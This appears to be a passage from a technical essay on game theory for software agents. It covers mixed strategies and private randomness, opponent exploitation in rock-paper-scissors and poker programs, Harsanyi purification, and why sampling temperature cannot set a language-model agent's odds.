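\text{Gap}_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \text{Gap}_{\text{old}} + A_i + \Theta + \sum_q M_q + \varepsilon_i .
$$

*Aᵢ* is the payoff player *i* could have gained over the blueprint in the part of the game under revision, and *εᵢ* is how much of that gain the refinement still misses. Each *M_q* measures how much opponent *q* could gain there, beyond its blueprint payoff, by best-responding to the change. *Θ* accounts for changes in the players' total payoff and is zero in poker if the house takes no cut.

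The program can compute a bound of this kind after each refinement and keep the blueprint if the bound is too high. In three-player Kuhn poker, which is related to the three-card game described earlier, a standard refinement method raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes in 29 percent of cases. In Leduc poker, a somewhat larger game, it did so in 2 percent. The check rejected all of these harmful refinements while accepting 41 percent of all refinements in Kuhn and 86 percent in Leduc. In six-player Kuhn poker, the check took about 27 seconds and the refinement took 170 minutes.

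Even a gap of zero is much weaker than the minimax guarantee, because it covers only one player deviating at a time. In the three-player pennies game, equal mixing by everyone has a gap of zero, but two colluders can still take 1 per round from the third player. The theorem also requires searching to the end of the game. Li and Huang leave open how to extend it to searches that stop early, as Pluribus's did.

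### When a private draw destroys trust

In a game of trust, the agent may be better off if the other side can see its draw, which it has so far wanted to keep secret. Kovařík and colleagues imagine that Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000, which it can use to make a $40,000 profit. The robot then either cooperates and splits the profit or defects and keeps her money. Payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first. The basic game has only the top and bottom rows.

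| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice trusts partially | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't inspect the robot, Bob does best to send one that defects, so she walks out and both get nothing. Suppose she can pay $2,000 for a simulation that reveals the robot's actual draw. The game then has an equilibrium in which Bob sends a defecting robot 2 percent of the time, and Alice simulates 80 percent of the time and trusts the robot without simulating it the rest of the time. In this equilibrium, Alice expects $17,600 and Bob $20,000.

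This no longer works if the simulation reveals only the robot's odds of cooperating. When the robot cooperates with probability *q*, Alice's expected payoff from trusting it is 20*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 120*q* − 100, which is positive for any *q* above 100/120, or about 83 percent. Bob can therefore replace a fully cooperative robot with one that cooperates at just above that rate. Alice will still trust it, since she can't get her simulation fee back, and Bob's expected payoff rises from $20,000 to about $33,300.

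But Alice anticipates this. She won't pay $2,000 to simulate the robot if doing so leads at best to a loan worth nothing to her on average. Without the threat of simulation, Bob again sends a robot that defects, and she walks out. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation can't make both players better off in any game where the simulated player sees the other's action before responding. The unpredictability that protects a rock-paper-scissors player prevents Bob from making a promise that Alice would pay to check.

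Simulation helps again if Alice can trust partially, for example by registering her business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks, and the robot can't tell which kind of trust she has chosen. Partial trust is worth 35*q* − 25 to her, which is more than full trust once *q* falls below 75/85, or about 88 percent. Her switch to partial trust at that point would reduce Bob's expected payoff from about $29,400 to $11,800, so he has a reason to stop lowering *q*. This leaves Alice some expected profit to pay the simulation fee. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob mostly sends the 88 percent robot and sometimes one that always defects, while Alice mixes between simulating and trusting partially without simulating. With a $2,000 fee, she expects about $3,400 and he expects about $17,200.

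A private draw can also make cooperation possible. In another of their examples, Bob must put his profits in a password-protected account after working with Alice. If she could simulate his exact choices, she could predict the password and take the money, so he would refuse to work with her. But if she can learn only his odds, a randomly generated password keeps the account safe. Whether hiding the draw helps depends on the game, and there is probably no simple test for this. Kovařík and colleagues show that deciding whether revealing the odds creates an equilibrium that is better for both players is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently for large games.

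### A tournament for programs that read each other

Members of the online forum LessWrong held a prisoner's dilemma tournament between programs. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each program received its opponent's source code and could run it before choosing. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries, some of them intricate. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored the opponent's code and acted at random.

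Luck explains much of that ranking. Three entries always cooperated, yet they scored 24, 28 and 26. One reader ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores. The three cooperators' averages were within a tenth of a point of each other, and the three random programs fell to third, sixth and seventh. The new winner cooperated with programs that always cooperated. It defected against all others after waiting nine seconds, so that opponents simulating it would run out of time.

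The random programs still finished in the top third, and participants gave an explanation that fits the trust game. A program that simulated a random opponent might see it cooperate, decide to cooperate in return, and then see it defect in the real match. Private randomness made these programs harder to predict, but it gave them no minimax protection, because the maximin strategy in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect with certainty. Defecting is also the best reply to an opponent that ignores your code. One participant expected the random programs to lose badly in a second tournament, since anyone could write a quick test for them and defect.

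## The case for adapting to opponents, and the rock-paper-scissors contests

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that picks each move with equal probability averages a score of zero even against a program that always plays rock, although the agent could win every round by playing paper. People who favor adapting to opponents object to these missed wins.

Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the agent's expected payoff when it plays *x* and the opponent plays *y*, and let *τ* be the strategy the opponent actually uses. Equilibrium play guarantees the value *V*, while adaptation aims for

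$$
\max_x u(x,\tau) \ge V .
$$

This maximum is never below *V*, because the equilibrium strategy is one of the choices of *x*. The excess over *V* is the opponent's exploitability. An equilibrium player gains part of this excess in some games, but none in rock-paper-scissors.

A single weak opponent is enough to make adapting worthwhile. *Rock paper scissors algorithms* (2011), a guide by a successful contestant, gives the example of a field of ten opponents, nine of which play at random while the tenth always plays rock. A random player wins half its matches. A player that always chooses paper wins 55 percent, since it beats the rock player and does no worse against the rest. The example works because no opponent in that field tries to exploit a player that always chooses paper.

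### Billings's contests

In September 1999 Darse Billings, a researcher at the University of Alberta, ran the First International RoShamBo Programming Competition, a rock-paper-scissors contest. Every program played every other in matches of 1,000 rounds. Programs had access to both sides' earlier moves in the current match, but not to the opponent's identity or any record of previous matches. Billings also entered deliberately weak programs, called "dummy bots" in Billings (2000), and warned entrants about them in advance.

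*RoShamBo Programming Competition* (Billings, 1999) barred an entry named Random (Optimal), which would have played each move with equal probability. Billings told entrants they shouldn't want to submit it anyway, because it couldn't exploit the weaker programs and was sure to finish in the middle of the rankings. He distinguished "optimal" play, which nobody can beat on average, from "maximal" play, which tries to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. He acknowledged that maximal play is risky, since a maximal player loses if an opponent out-thinks it.

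One ranking added up the points from all matches, so it rewarded large wins over weak programs. Another counted matches won. According to Bédard-Couture and Kharma's *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm*, a margin of 50 points or less counted as a tie. When one side chooses each move with equal probability, the margin has a standard deviation of about 26 points, so Random (Optimal) would have tied about 95 percent of its matches against any opponent.

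According to a contest report quoted by Boing Boing (2002), Dan Egnor's program Iocaine Powder came first in all 25 runs of the open tournament and in all six further sets of 25 runs for the "Best of the Best" event. In the second contest, in July 2000, Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg finished first and Iocaine Powder third, according to the International Computer Games Association's page *Roshambo*.

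These contests didn't test private draws. Billings wanted reproducible results, so entries that generated their own random numbers had to use a fixed seed. Tim Dierks submitted Nostradamus, a program that reverse-engineered the random number function in the tournament software and scored 100 percent against Random (Optimal). Billings declared it the winner of an unofficial class and kept it out of the real event.

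### How Iocaine Powder chooses a move

Iocaine Powder begins with several predictors, which are simple methods for guessing the next move. Lanctot and colleagues list random guessing, a count of the most frequent moves, and history matching with six lengths of history. History matching looks for an earlier point in the match that resembles the present. For example, if the opponent has played rock, paper, scissors, rock, rock, paper, the last two moves also appeared at the start, where scissors followed them, so the method predicts scissors.

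A clever opponent may anticipate Iocaine Powder's reply to such a prediction, or may run the same predictor on Iocaine Powder's moves, so the program derives six replies from each predictor. The predictor might, for example, predict rock from the opponent's moves and paper from the program's own.

| Assumption about the opponent | Opponent's move | Winning reply |
|---|---|---|
| It continues its pattern | Rock | Paper |
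| It anticipates that paper | Scissors | Rock |
| It anticipates that rock | Paper | Scissors |
| It has predicted the program's own pattern, paper | Scissors | Rock |
| It anticipates that rock | Paper | Scissors |
| It anticipates that scissors | Rock | Paper |

The reasoning could go on forever, but with three moves it returns to its starting point after three steps, so each half of the table is complete.

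The program then has to choose among the replies from all its predictors. After every round it checks how each candidate would have done, then plays the one with the best record next. If the opponent starts reasoning one step further, that candidate begins to lose and another overtakes it. *Rock paper scissors algorithms* describes refinements that came into use, such as multiplying every score by about 0.9 after each round so that old successes fade. The guide also recommends keeping random play among the candidates, because its score stays near zero and it therefore takes over when all the others have been losing.

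Greenberg keeps this design and adds more predictors and more advanced history matching. Nobody has documented it in much more detail. Bédard-Couture and Kharma note that the source code is online but unexplained, which makes its improvements hard to understand.

In 2011 Byron Knoll reopened the competition as a website, RPSContest, with a running leaderboard. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* also begins by discouraging random entries. These win about half their matches and rank near the middle, while the top programs win 80 to 90 percent. When Bédard-Couture and Kharma examined the leaderboard for their 2019 paper, the second-ranked program was very similar to Iocaine Powder but had more levels of second-guessing.

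### What the contest programs earn and risk

The 43 programs that Lanctot and colleagues assembled are this old population, with 42 from the first contest plus Greenberg. They ran 1,000 matches between each pair and measured each program's population return and within-population exploitability. Population return is a program's average score per match against an opponent drawn at random from the 43. Within-population exploitability is its average loss to whichever of the 43 does best against it. Both are in points per 1,000 rounds.

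| Player | Population return | Within-population exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.00 | 5.00 |
| Language model (Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters) | 201.00 | 45.80 |
| RandBot, a random program in the population | 0.23 | 1.20 |
| Uniform play, as a separate baseline | 0.00 | 9.31 |

Billings's forecast was correct. RandBot ranks 27th of 43 by population return, and 17th by population return minus exploitability. Greenberg earns almost 290 points a match more than RandBot, and no program in the field beats Greenberg by more than a few points. These results are the strongest quantitative evidence for adapting to opponents.

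Adaptation also works against unfamiliar opponents. Lanctot and colleagues trained a learning program on 33 of the bots and tested it on the other ten, repeating this with 50 different splits. It averaged 120 to 130 points a match against the bots it had not trained on. The language model, Chinchilla, had no training on the game. It predicted the opponent's next move from the history of moves, and the software played whatever beat that prediction. Chinchilla dates from 2022, so its score is a poor guide to what current models could do.

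The same pattern appears in poker. *CEO-Poker* (Li, 2026) describes a system that shifts between a cautious policy and an exploitative one. Against clearly flawed opponents, it won much more than Slumbot, a strong near-equilibrium program, did, but it could not beat Slumbot head-to-head.

The table's exploitability column gives 9.31 for uniform play, whose true exploitability is zero if its draws are private. Lanctot and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The first is that they took the maximum over noisy estimates. Each opponent's average result differs a little from zero by luck, and the largest of the 43 averages is likely to be one that luck raised. If each average covers 50 matches, as the paper's description of the baselines suggests, luck alone would produce a maximum of about 8. RandBot's averages cover 1,000 matches, and its figure is much lower. The second reason is that the random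 number generators were deterministic, so an accidental match between two sequences can recur instead of averaging out.

For Greenberg, the error probably runs the other way, because its 3.65 is the worst result against 42 programs written before Greenberg's contest. A program written to beat it could do far better. To get some idea of how much better, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning programs against each bot. The best of the eight won 420 points a match on average, compared with 316 for the best opponent already in the population, although none of the eight could see more than the last ten rounds.

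The language model is an extreme case. The software always took the model's most probable prediction and played the move that beats it, so the agent had a pure strategy. Anyone with a copy of the model and the prompt could have computed each move in advance and won all 1,000 rounds. The agent's measured exploitability was only 45.80 because no program in the population had a copy of the model.

### Limiting the risk with a restricted Nash response

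Agents don't have to choose between full exploitation and none. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed the restricted Nash response. The agent builds a model *τ* of its opponent and assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise does whatever hurts the agent most. It then solves

$$
\max_x \Big[\, p\,u(x,\tau) + (1-p)\min_y u(x,y) \Big].
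$$

At *p* = 0 this is maximin play, and at *p* = 1 it is a best response to the model.

The simple contest program from earlier plays 20 percent rock, 20 percent paper and 60 percent scissors. Rock earns 0.4 per round against it, paper −0.4 and scissors 0. If the agent's probabilities are *r*, *q* and *s* for rock, paper and scissors, its expected payoff against the model is 0.4(*r* − *q*). The agent's worst-case payoff is the smallest of *q* − *s*, *s* − *r* and *r* − *q*, its payoffs against rock, paper and scissors respectively. Solving the problem for each *p* gives three policies.

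| Trust in the model, *p* | Agent's policy | Payoff if the model is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5/9 | Equal odds | 0 | 0 |
| Between 5/9 and 5/6 | Rock 2/3, scissors 1/3 | 0.27 | −0.33 |
| Above 5/6 | Always rock | 0.40 | −1 |

The middle policy keeps two thirds of the available gain while taking one third of the risk. It adds scissors because the main danger in playing rock is that the opponent switches to paper. Johanson and colleagues proved that a restricted Nash response always makes an efficient trade of this kind, meaning that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model.

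Lanctot and colleagues borrowed the idea for a learning program called PopRL, which trained partly against the 43 bots and partly against another copy of itself. It reached a population return of 258.00 with an exploitability of 10.98, close to Iocaine Powder on both measures.

The weak point is *p*, which should reflect how far the agent can trust its model of the opponent. The model is based on the opponent's past moves, so an opponent who knows the rule can play predictably until the agent trusts the model enough to be exploited.

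### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, remove this weakness by tying the risk to what the opponent has already lost. The agent keeps a budget *k*, which starts at zero. In round *t* it may use any strategy *xₜ* whose worst-case expected payoff is at least *V* − *kₜ*, and it picks the one that does best against its model. After seeing the opponent's action *bₜ*, it updates the budget:

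$$
k_{t+1} = k_t + u(x_t, b_t) - V .
$$

This is safe because the agent never risks more than its budget, so the budget can't fall below zero. Adding up the updates over *T* rounds gives a total expected payoff of *TV* plus the final budget. The agent's expected payoff therefore averages at least *V* per round, even against an opponent who knows the entire rule, as long as the draws stay private.

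The update uses the expected payoff of the agent's odds against *bₜ*, not whether the agent won the round. A player using equal odds wins many rounds by luck against a perfect opponent. If the player gambled with those wins, the opponent could take them back, but the player would have no similar way to recover its unlucky losses.

Ganzfried and Sandholm call an opponent's action a gift if another action would have earned the opponent more against the agent's equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, every action does equally well against an agent that plays all three with equal probability, so even an opponent that plays rock 1,000 times in a row gives no gifts. The budget therefore stays at zero, and the agent can never deviate from equilibrium. All of Greenberg's 288 points came from giving up the equilibrium guarantee.

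Safe exploitation is possible only in games where the opponent can make outright mistakes. Suppose the opponent has a fourth option, stalling, which gives the agent 1/3 whatever the agent does. The equilibrium odds and the value of zero don't change, since stalling only hurts the opponent. If the opponent stalls once while the agent plays equal odds, the budget rises to 1/3, which is just enough for the agent to try the middle policy in the table above for one round.

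- If the opponent plays scissors, the policy has an expected payoff of 2/3 and the budget rises to 1. The agent can now afford to play rock with certainty.
- If the opponent plays rock or paper, the expected payoff is −1/3. The budget returns to zero and the agent goes back to equal odds.

Either way, the opponent can't win back more than it gave away. Ganzfried and Sandholm tested the approach in Kuhn's three-card poker. Their more aggressive safe methods earned significantly more than an agent that only chose among equilibrium strategies. Against strong opponents that changed their play, all the safe methods also did significantly better than best-responding to a model of the opponent, which offered no protection against such changes.

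### When the adaptive program is public

Defenders of equilibrium play reply that an adaptive program is also predictable. An opponent with the code can run it on the history of the match to see which move comes next. The opponent can also play a pattern until the program adapts to it, then switch to moves that beat the program's response.

Many adaptive programs protect themselves by returning to random play when their predictions fail, but this doesn't stop a well-informed opponent. Bédard-Couture and Kharma's program evolves sets of prediction rules and tracks each set's recent accuracy. Each prediction moves the accuracy score 40 percent of the way to 1 if it is correct, or to 0 if it is wrong. The program acts on its best prediction only when the score is at least 0.75 and otherwise plays at random.

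In a simplified version with a single rule, an opponent can follow the expected pattern for two rounds, losing nothing on average because the program is playing at random. The score climbs from 0.49 to 0.69 and then to 0.82. In the third round the program acts on its prediction, and the opponent, anticipating this, breaks the pattern and wins. The score drops back to 0.49 and the cycle repeats. The opponent wins 333 points per 1,000 rounds from a program that returns to random play after every mistake. The real program has 500 competing sets of rules and would be harder to steer, but an opponent could still simulate everything except its random choices.

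Entrants in the first contest argued about this in the newsgroup thread where Billings announced the rules. Lee Daniel Crocker described an entry that plays predictably for several turns and then switches to beat any opponent that has learned the pattern. Jason Hutchens, whose program later came third, thought such an entry would always lose more during the predictable turns than it gained by switching. David desJardins answered that any opponent that doesn't play at random must be beatable by some strategy. He is right about a player who knows how the other program learns, and as the example shows, playing predictably loses nothing on average while the opponent plays at random. Hutchens's doubt is reasonable for a player who has to guess how the other program learns.

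FreqBot2, one of the contest programs, adapts by playing whatever beats its opponent's most frequent move, and it loses 999 points out of 1,000 to the opponent it does worst against. Stronger entrants are also fairly predictable. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each program's next move from the history of play. For the contestants' entries, it was right between 48 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the program, compared with 33 percent for random guessing.

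However, some evidence suggests that making a program's code public does not by itself ruin its results. The source code for Egnor's Iocaine Powder was available before the second contest, and most of the new entries drew on it, yet the program still came third. RPSContest puts every submission in the public domain and encourages contestants to copy each other, and its best programs keep winning.

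However, the contests gave entrants little reason to attack a particular rival. Opponents were anonymous, programs had only seconds of computing time per match, and beating one strong program improved only one of many results. Someone facing a deployed agent, by contrast, may know exactly which program it is and be able to play it repeatedly for money. *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice* suggests tuning a program in advance against its competitors' published code, and its author is surprised to have seen so little discussion of this.

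The same essay describes "Henny", an adaptive strategy that does keep a private random draw. It picks one of the opponent's past moves at random and plays the move that beats it. If the opponent has played 30 rocks, 45 papers and 25 scissors, Henny plays paper 30 percent of the time, scissors 45 percent and rock 25 percent. The essay calls the strategy essentially unexploitable in the long run, but an opponent who knows it can expect to gain 0.15 points in the next round by playing rock, which beats scissors 45 percent of the time and loses to paper 30 percent. That is far less than the full point a deterministic program would lose, but Henny also exploits opponents much less. It gains nothing from an opponent who repeats rock, paper, scissors forever, because the three moves are equally common.

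## The case for private information instead of dice

In any mixed equilibrium, as in matching pennies, a player has no reason of its own to follow the dice. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, prove that strategies form a mixed equilibrium exactly when each action a player might draw is a best response. So a player who ignores the dice and picks one of those actions loses nothing, as long as the opponent doesn't change strategy.

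Some theorists conclude that players don't need dice. A fixed rule that responds to private facts can look random to anyone who doesn't know those facts, and it can also give the player a reason for each action.

### Doubts about tossing coins

In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) finds it hard to accept that serious people would base important decisions on a coin toss. He adds that a player's randomizing serves only to keep the others from deviating. In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) argues more broadly that the usual reading of "strategy" doesn't match how game theorists apply it.

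Osborne and Rubinstein grant that people sometimes randomize on purpose, but they think the motive usually differs from those in a mixed equilibrium. A tax authority that audits at random cares what the odds of an audit are and wants taxpayers to know them. A child playing matching pennies with fingers is trying to guess the other child's choice or to mislead them.

Zollman (2020) argues in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that a player in a contest wants the opponent to be uncertain about its move. The player randomizes only because it can't arrange this without becoming uncertain too. Going to Aleppo for certain would serve you as well as Ahmed's coin if Death couldn't foresee it.

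The indifference problem is less serious for an agent with a public policy, whose owner is in much the same position as the tax authority. If anyone can download the agent's strategy, an opponent can check whether its odds have changed, which answers Zollman's question about how the opponent could know. Software also needs no motive to carry out the action it has sampled. But private information might still spare the owner from having to supply secret random numbers.

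### Harsanyi's answer

John Harsanyi offered a solution to the indifference problem in 1973. A payoff table is only approximate, because players have slight preferences that others can't see. These preferences can break the tie between actions.

Suppose each player of matching pennies gets a small private bonus for showing heads, whether or not the coins match. The bonus is equally likely to be any number between −*e* and *e*, so it may be a penalty. The two bonuses are independent, and each player knows only its own. If player 2 shows heads with probability *q*, player 1 expects 2*q* − 1 + *b* from heads, where *b* is its bonus, and 1 − 2*q* from tails. Heads is better when

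$$
b > 2 - 4q .
$$

At *q* = 1/2 the right-hand side is zero, so player 1 should show heads exactly when its bonus is positive, which happens half the time. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so the two rules are best responses to each other. They are also the only equilibrium. If player 2 showed heads more than half the time, so would player 1. But player 2 wants the coins to differ, so it would then have to show heads less than half the time, which contradicts the assumption.

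Each player follows a rule based on a private bonus instead of tossing a coin. A player with a bonus of 0.03 shows heads and would lose 0.03 on average by switching to tails. An opponent who knows the rule but not the bonus still faces even odds.

As *e* shrinks, the game approaches ordinary matching pennies, while the rule and the odds stay the same. Players have less reason to follow the rule, though, because a player who breaks it loses only *e*/2 per round on average, or 0.005 of a coin when *e* = 0.01.

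The bonuses don't have to be symmetric, and in Zollman's version they favor heads on average. If they range from −0.1 to 0.2, a player who showed heads whenever its bonus was positive would do so two thirds of the time and be exploitable. In equilibrium, player 1 shows heads only when its bonus exceeds about 0.046, and player 2 only when its bonus exceeds about 0.053. They show heads about 51 and 49 percent of the time, respectively, and both figures approach 50 percent as the range shrinks.

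Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, applies the method to a game with uneven odds. Two people want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. A player gets 2 if both attend that player's favorite, 1 if both attend the other's favorite, and 0 if they go to different concerts. In the mixed equilibrium, each chooses their own favorite with probability 2/3. Osborne gives each player a private mood, equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and adds *σ* times the mood to the player's payoff from Bach. The Bach lover then chooses Bach whenever their mood is above −1/(2*σ* + 3). The probability of this is 65.6 percent at *σ* = 0.1 and approaches 2/3 as *σ* shrinks toward 0.

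### What the theorem requires

Harsanyi's general result replaces each player's payoff *uᵢ*(*a*) from a combination of actions *a* with

$$
u_i(a) + \gamma\,\varepsilon_i(a),
$$

where only player *i* observes the disturbances *εᵢ*(*a*), and *γ* sets their size. In Osborne's statement of the theorem, for almost any finite game and almost any of its mixed equilibria, the disturbed games have pure-strategy equilibria whose odds approach the mixed ones as *γ* goes to zero. In these equilibria, almost every player strictly prefers its own action.

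The disturbances must be independent of one another and have smooth, continuous distributions, so that no single value has positive probability. The mixed equilibrium must also be regular, meaning that the equations defining it have a nonzero Jacobian determinant, so a small change in payoffs moves the equilibrium only slightly. In almost all finite payoff tables, every equilibrium is regular, but tables derived from games with several moves often contain built-in ties and may be exceptions.

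Private payoffs can also complicate play when someone moves more than once. *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Bhaskar and Stinchcombe, 2024) examines the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue. Reasoning backward from the end predicts that player 1 will stop at once. If she continues, player 2 can't be confident that she will act as predicted later, because her first move may reflect an unusual private payoff. This is true even if the payoff disturbances are independent and tiny. A fair coin toss, by contrast, gives an opponent no information about the next toss.

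The results are more favorable in zero-sum games. In *Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria*, Ellison and Fudenberg (1998) study players who differ in their payoffs and learn from experience. They conclude that equilibria in which players use every action are generically stable in these games.

### Cards and other signals

Private information can replace dice without changing anyone's preferences. Richard Bellman and David Blackwell noticed this in poker in 1949. In Zollman's simplified version of their game, each player puts in $1. The bettor holds a hidden card, equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, while the responder's card lies face up. The bettor may bet another $2, and the responder must then match the bet or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

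Suppose the responder's card is 0.6. The bettor should bet with every higher card and bluff with one third of the lower ones. It can roll a die to decide when to bluff, or it can bluff whenever its card is below 0.2. Either way, it bets with a winning card 40 percent of the time and a losing card 20 percent of the time, so one bet in three is a bluff. If the responder matches a bet, it loses $2 two thirds of the time and gains $4 one third of the time, so on average matching is no better than folding. Bellman and Blackwell wrote that the bettor "allows the game, which furnishes a random card, to do the bluffing." The bettor can even publish its rule, because the responder can't see the bettor's card.

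Aumann and four colleagues found a much more general version in *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (1983). Under fairly weak conditions on what the players know, a player can replace any mixed strategy with a pure one that depends on its private signal, without appreciably changing anyone's expected payoff, whatever strategies the other players use. Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, this result needs no disturbed payoffs and covers strategies that aren't part of an equilibrium, but it doesn't give the player a strict reason to follow the pure strategy.

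The other players' signals may even be related to the player's own, as long as they leave a continuous range of possibilities for it. In an example that Roy Radner and Robert Rosenthal published in 1982, two players of matching pennies each see a number between 0 and 1. Player 1's number is never the larger, and all such pairs are equally likely. If player 1 shows heads whenever its number is below 0.5, a player 2 who sees 0.5 can be sure of heads. Player 1 can fix this by dividing the range into 1,000 equal strips and alternating between heads and tails from one strip to the next. If player 2 then sees 0.5, player 1's number could be in any of 250 heads strips or 250 tails strips. If player 2 sees a slightly different number, there may be one extra strip of one kind, which moves the odds by only about 0.1 percentage points. Small imbalances like this always remain, so private information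 replaces dice only approximately in this case.

*On the Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies in Games with Infinite Action* (2021) extends the result to games with a continuum of actions, such as choosing a price. Its motivation is an old complaint that a player must prepare its own randomizing device to use a mixed strategy.

Aumann's 1987 paper explains mixed strategies without payoff disturbances or randomizing devices. In matching pennies, each player knows what it will do, and the even odds describe only the other player's uncertainty about it. The other players know how a player would act on each possible piece of information, but not which piece it has. This is a good description of an agent with a public policy and private inputs. Osborne and Rubinstein object that this interpretation predicts very little, because any action in the mix is consistent with it. It also doesn't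 explain how the agent's owner can create the uncertainty that the defense depends on.

### The chance of discovery as private information

In Reny and Robson's model, a player's private information is *t*, the probability it assigns to the opponent finding out its mixed strategy. In matching pennies, a player with any *t* above zero strictly prefers the equilibrium odds, as in the earlier example with a 5 percent chance of discovery.

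The concert game works differently, because the Bach lover would like the other person to discover a firm plan to attend Bach and go along with it. Let *q* be the probability that someone who hasn't discovered the plan chooses Bach. Choosing Bach is better than choosing Stravinsky when

$$
2t + 2q(1-t) > t + (1-q)(1-t) .
$$

If *q* is slightly below 1/3, Bach lovers with a high *t* always choose Bach, and those with a very low *t* always choose Stravinsky. To someone who doesn't know *t*, this looks like a mixed strategy, even though no player is randomizing.

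Reny and Robson therefore interpret an equilibrium mix as partly deliberate randomization and partly the opponent's uncertainty about which randomization the player will use. They show that deliberate randomization occurs whenever the best replies form a cycle, as in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. If anyone can download an agent's policy, *t* is close to 1 and everyone knows it, so differences in *t* can hide very little, and the agent must still randomize deliberately in contests with cyclic best replies.

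### When the policy is public

Poker players sometimes make their play harder to predict by basing it on details such as how long they have been at the table or how much money an opponent has. Zollman notes that opponents who don't know which details matter will struggle to learn the rule. This doesn't work for an agent with a public policy, since its opponents know the rule and can see the clock and the chips. To stay unpredictable, such an agent has to base its choices on information its opponents can't see.

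Osborne and Rubinstein argue that anyone who explains a mixed equilibrium through private information should specify the private facts and show that they are rich enough to produce the required odds. They also consider such behavior fragile. If a manager's decisions depend on what he eats for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs can alter how often he takes each action.

These theorems are about abstract players, so we can only infer what they imply for artificial agents. Suppose an agent that buys for a user must choose between two auctions. A rival gains 1 at the agent's expense by attending the same auction and loses 1 otherwise, so the game is matching pennies. The agent knows the most its user would pay, and its public rule is to attend the first auction if that amount is above $150. If half of all users would pay more than $150, the agent is equally likely to attend either auction.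 If demand rises and 60 percent would, the rival can gain an average of 0.2 per round by always attending the first auction.

A rival may also have information correlated with the user's valuation. Suppose it can see the user's postcode and use it to guess correctly 70 percent of the time whether the valuation is above $150. It then gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per round, even if the agent attends each auction exactly half the time overall.

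The agent could copy the trick with the thin strips by choosing the first auction when its user's valuation is an even number of dollars. A postcode probably reveals little about whether the valuation is even, but people like round numbers. If 60 percent of users name a multiple of ten and the rest are equally likely to name an odd or an even number, 80 percent of the valuations are even, and the rival gains 0.6 per round. Even if all last digits were equally common, the agent would only be using the valuation as a makeshift random number generator.

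A confidential instruction has similar weaknesses. If the owner only chooses whether the agent should favor the first or the second auction, the instruction has at most one bit of entropy. A long instruction may have little more if the owner writes it from a standard template. The agent might also reveal the instruction in a message.

Repeated play makes the problem much worse. If the user's valuation doesn't change, the agent's first choice shows the rival which side of $150 it is on. The rival then wins every later round, or 999 points on average over a match of 1,000 rounds. Now suppose that before each round the valuation is replaced by a new, independent one with probability *s*, and otherwise stays the same. A rival who expects the agent to repeat its last choice is right with probability 1 − *s*/2, so it gains on average

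$$
\left(1-\frac{s}{2}\right)-\frac{s}{2} = 1-s .
$$

The rival gains 0.9 per round if the valuation changes in one round out of ten, and 0.5 if it changes in half the rounds. The gain disappears only when the valuation is new every round, like a poker player's card after each shuffle. An agent that serves a different user each time comes closest to this, provided the users' valuations are unrelated.

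A more elaborate rule could use a different part of the same valuation in each round. If the valuation is equally likely to be any of 1,024 amounts, it has 10 bits of entropy, enough for ten independent choices with even odds. But a rival who knows the rule and has seen all ten choices can work out the exact valuation. The rival can then predict every later choice and also knows the most the user would pay, neither of which it could learn from past coin tosses.

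In the 1960s, Aumann and Maschler studied repeated zero-sum games in which one player privately knows which payoff table applies. A small game of this kind shows how dice can protect private information. An agent's user wants either paintings or vases, with equal probability, and this preference is fixed for the whole match. In each round, the agent pursues one kind of item while a rival blocks one kind. The agent earns 1 if it pursues the kind its user wants and the rival blocks the other, and 0 otherwise. The rival sees which kind the agent pursues but not what it earns.

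If the agent always pursues what the user wants, its expected payoff in the first round is 1/2. The rival then knows the user's preference and blocks those items in every later round, so the agent's expected total over 1,000 rounds is still 1/2. If the agent ignores the preference and tosses a private coin each round, the rival learns nothing, and the agent's expected payoff is 1/4 per round, or 250 in total. Acting on the private information is better in a single round, but over a long match the agent needs private random draws to keep that information secret.

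## Whether language models can mix without a tool

An agent built on a language model already has a source of randomness, because software samples every token the model writes. For this sampling to serve as the agent's private draw, the output has to vary from run to run, which the token sampler can ensure; the agent has to decide to randomize instead of looking for the single best action; and its draws have to follow the right probabilities. An agent that should play rock a third of the time is easy to beat if it plays rock 90 percent of the time, even if its other moves are unpredictable.

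### Why temperature doesn't set the odds

The obvious remedy for an agent that varies too little is a higher temperature. Suppose a model answers with one of two tokens, and its score for the first exceeds its score for the second by *g*. The temperature formula given earlier then makes the ratio of their probabilities

$$
\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{g/\tau}.
$$

As *τ* rises, this ratio falls toward 1 but never below it. A higher temperature therefore moves any distribution toward equal odds, regardless of the odds the agent needs. If the agent should play Left one time in eight but the model favors Left, the probability of Left stays above one half at every temperature.

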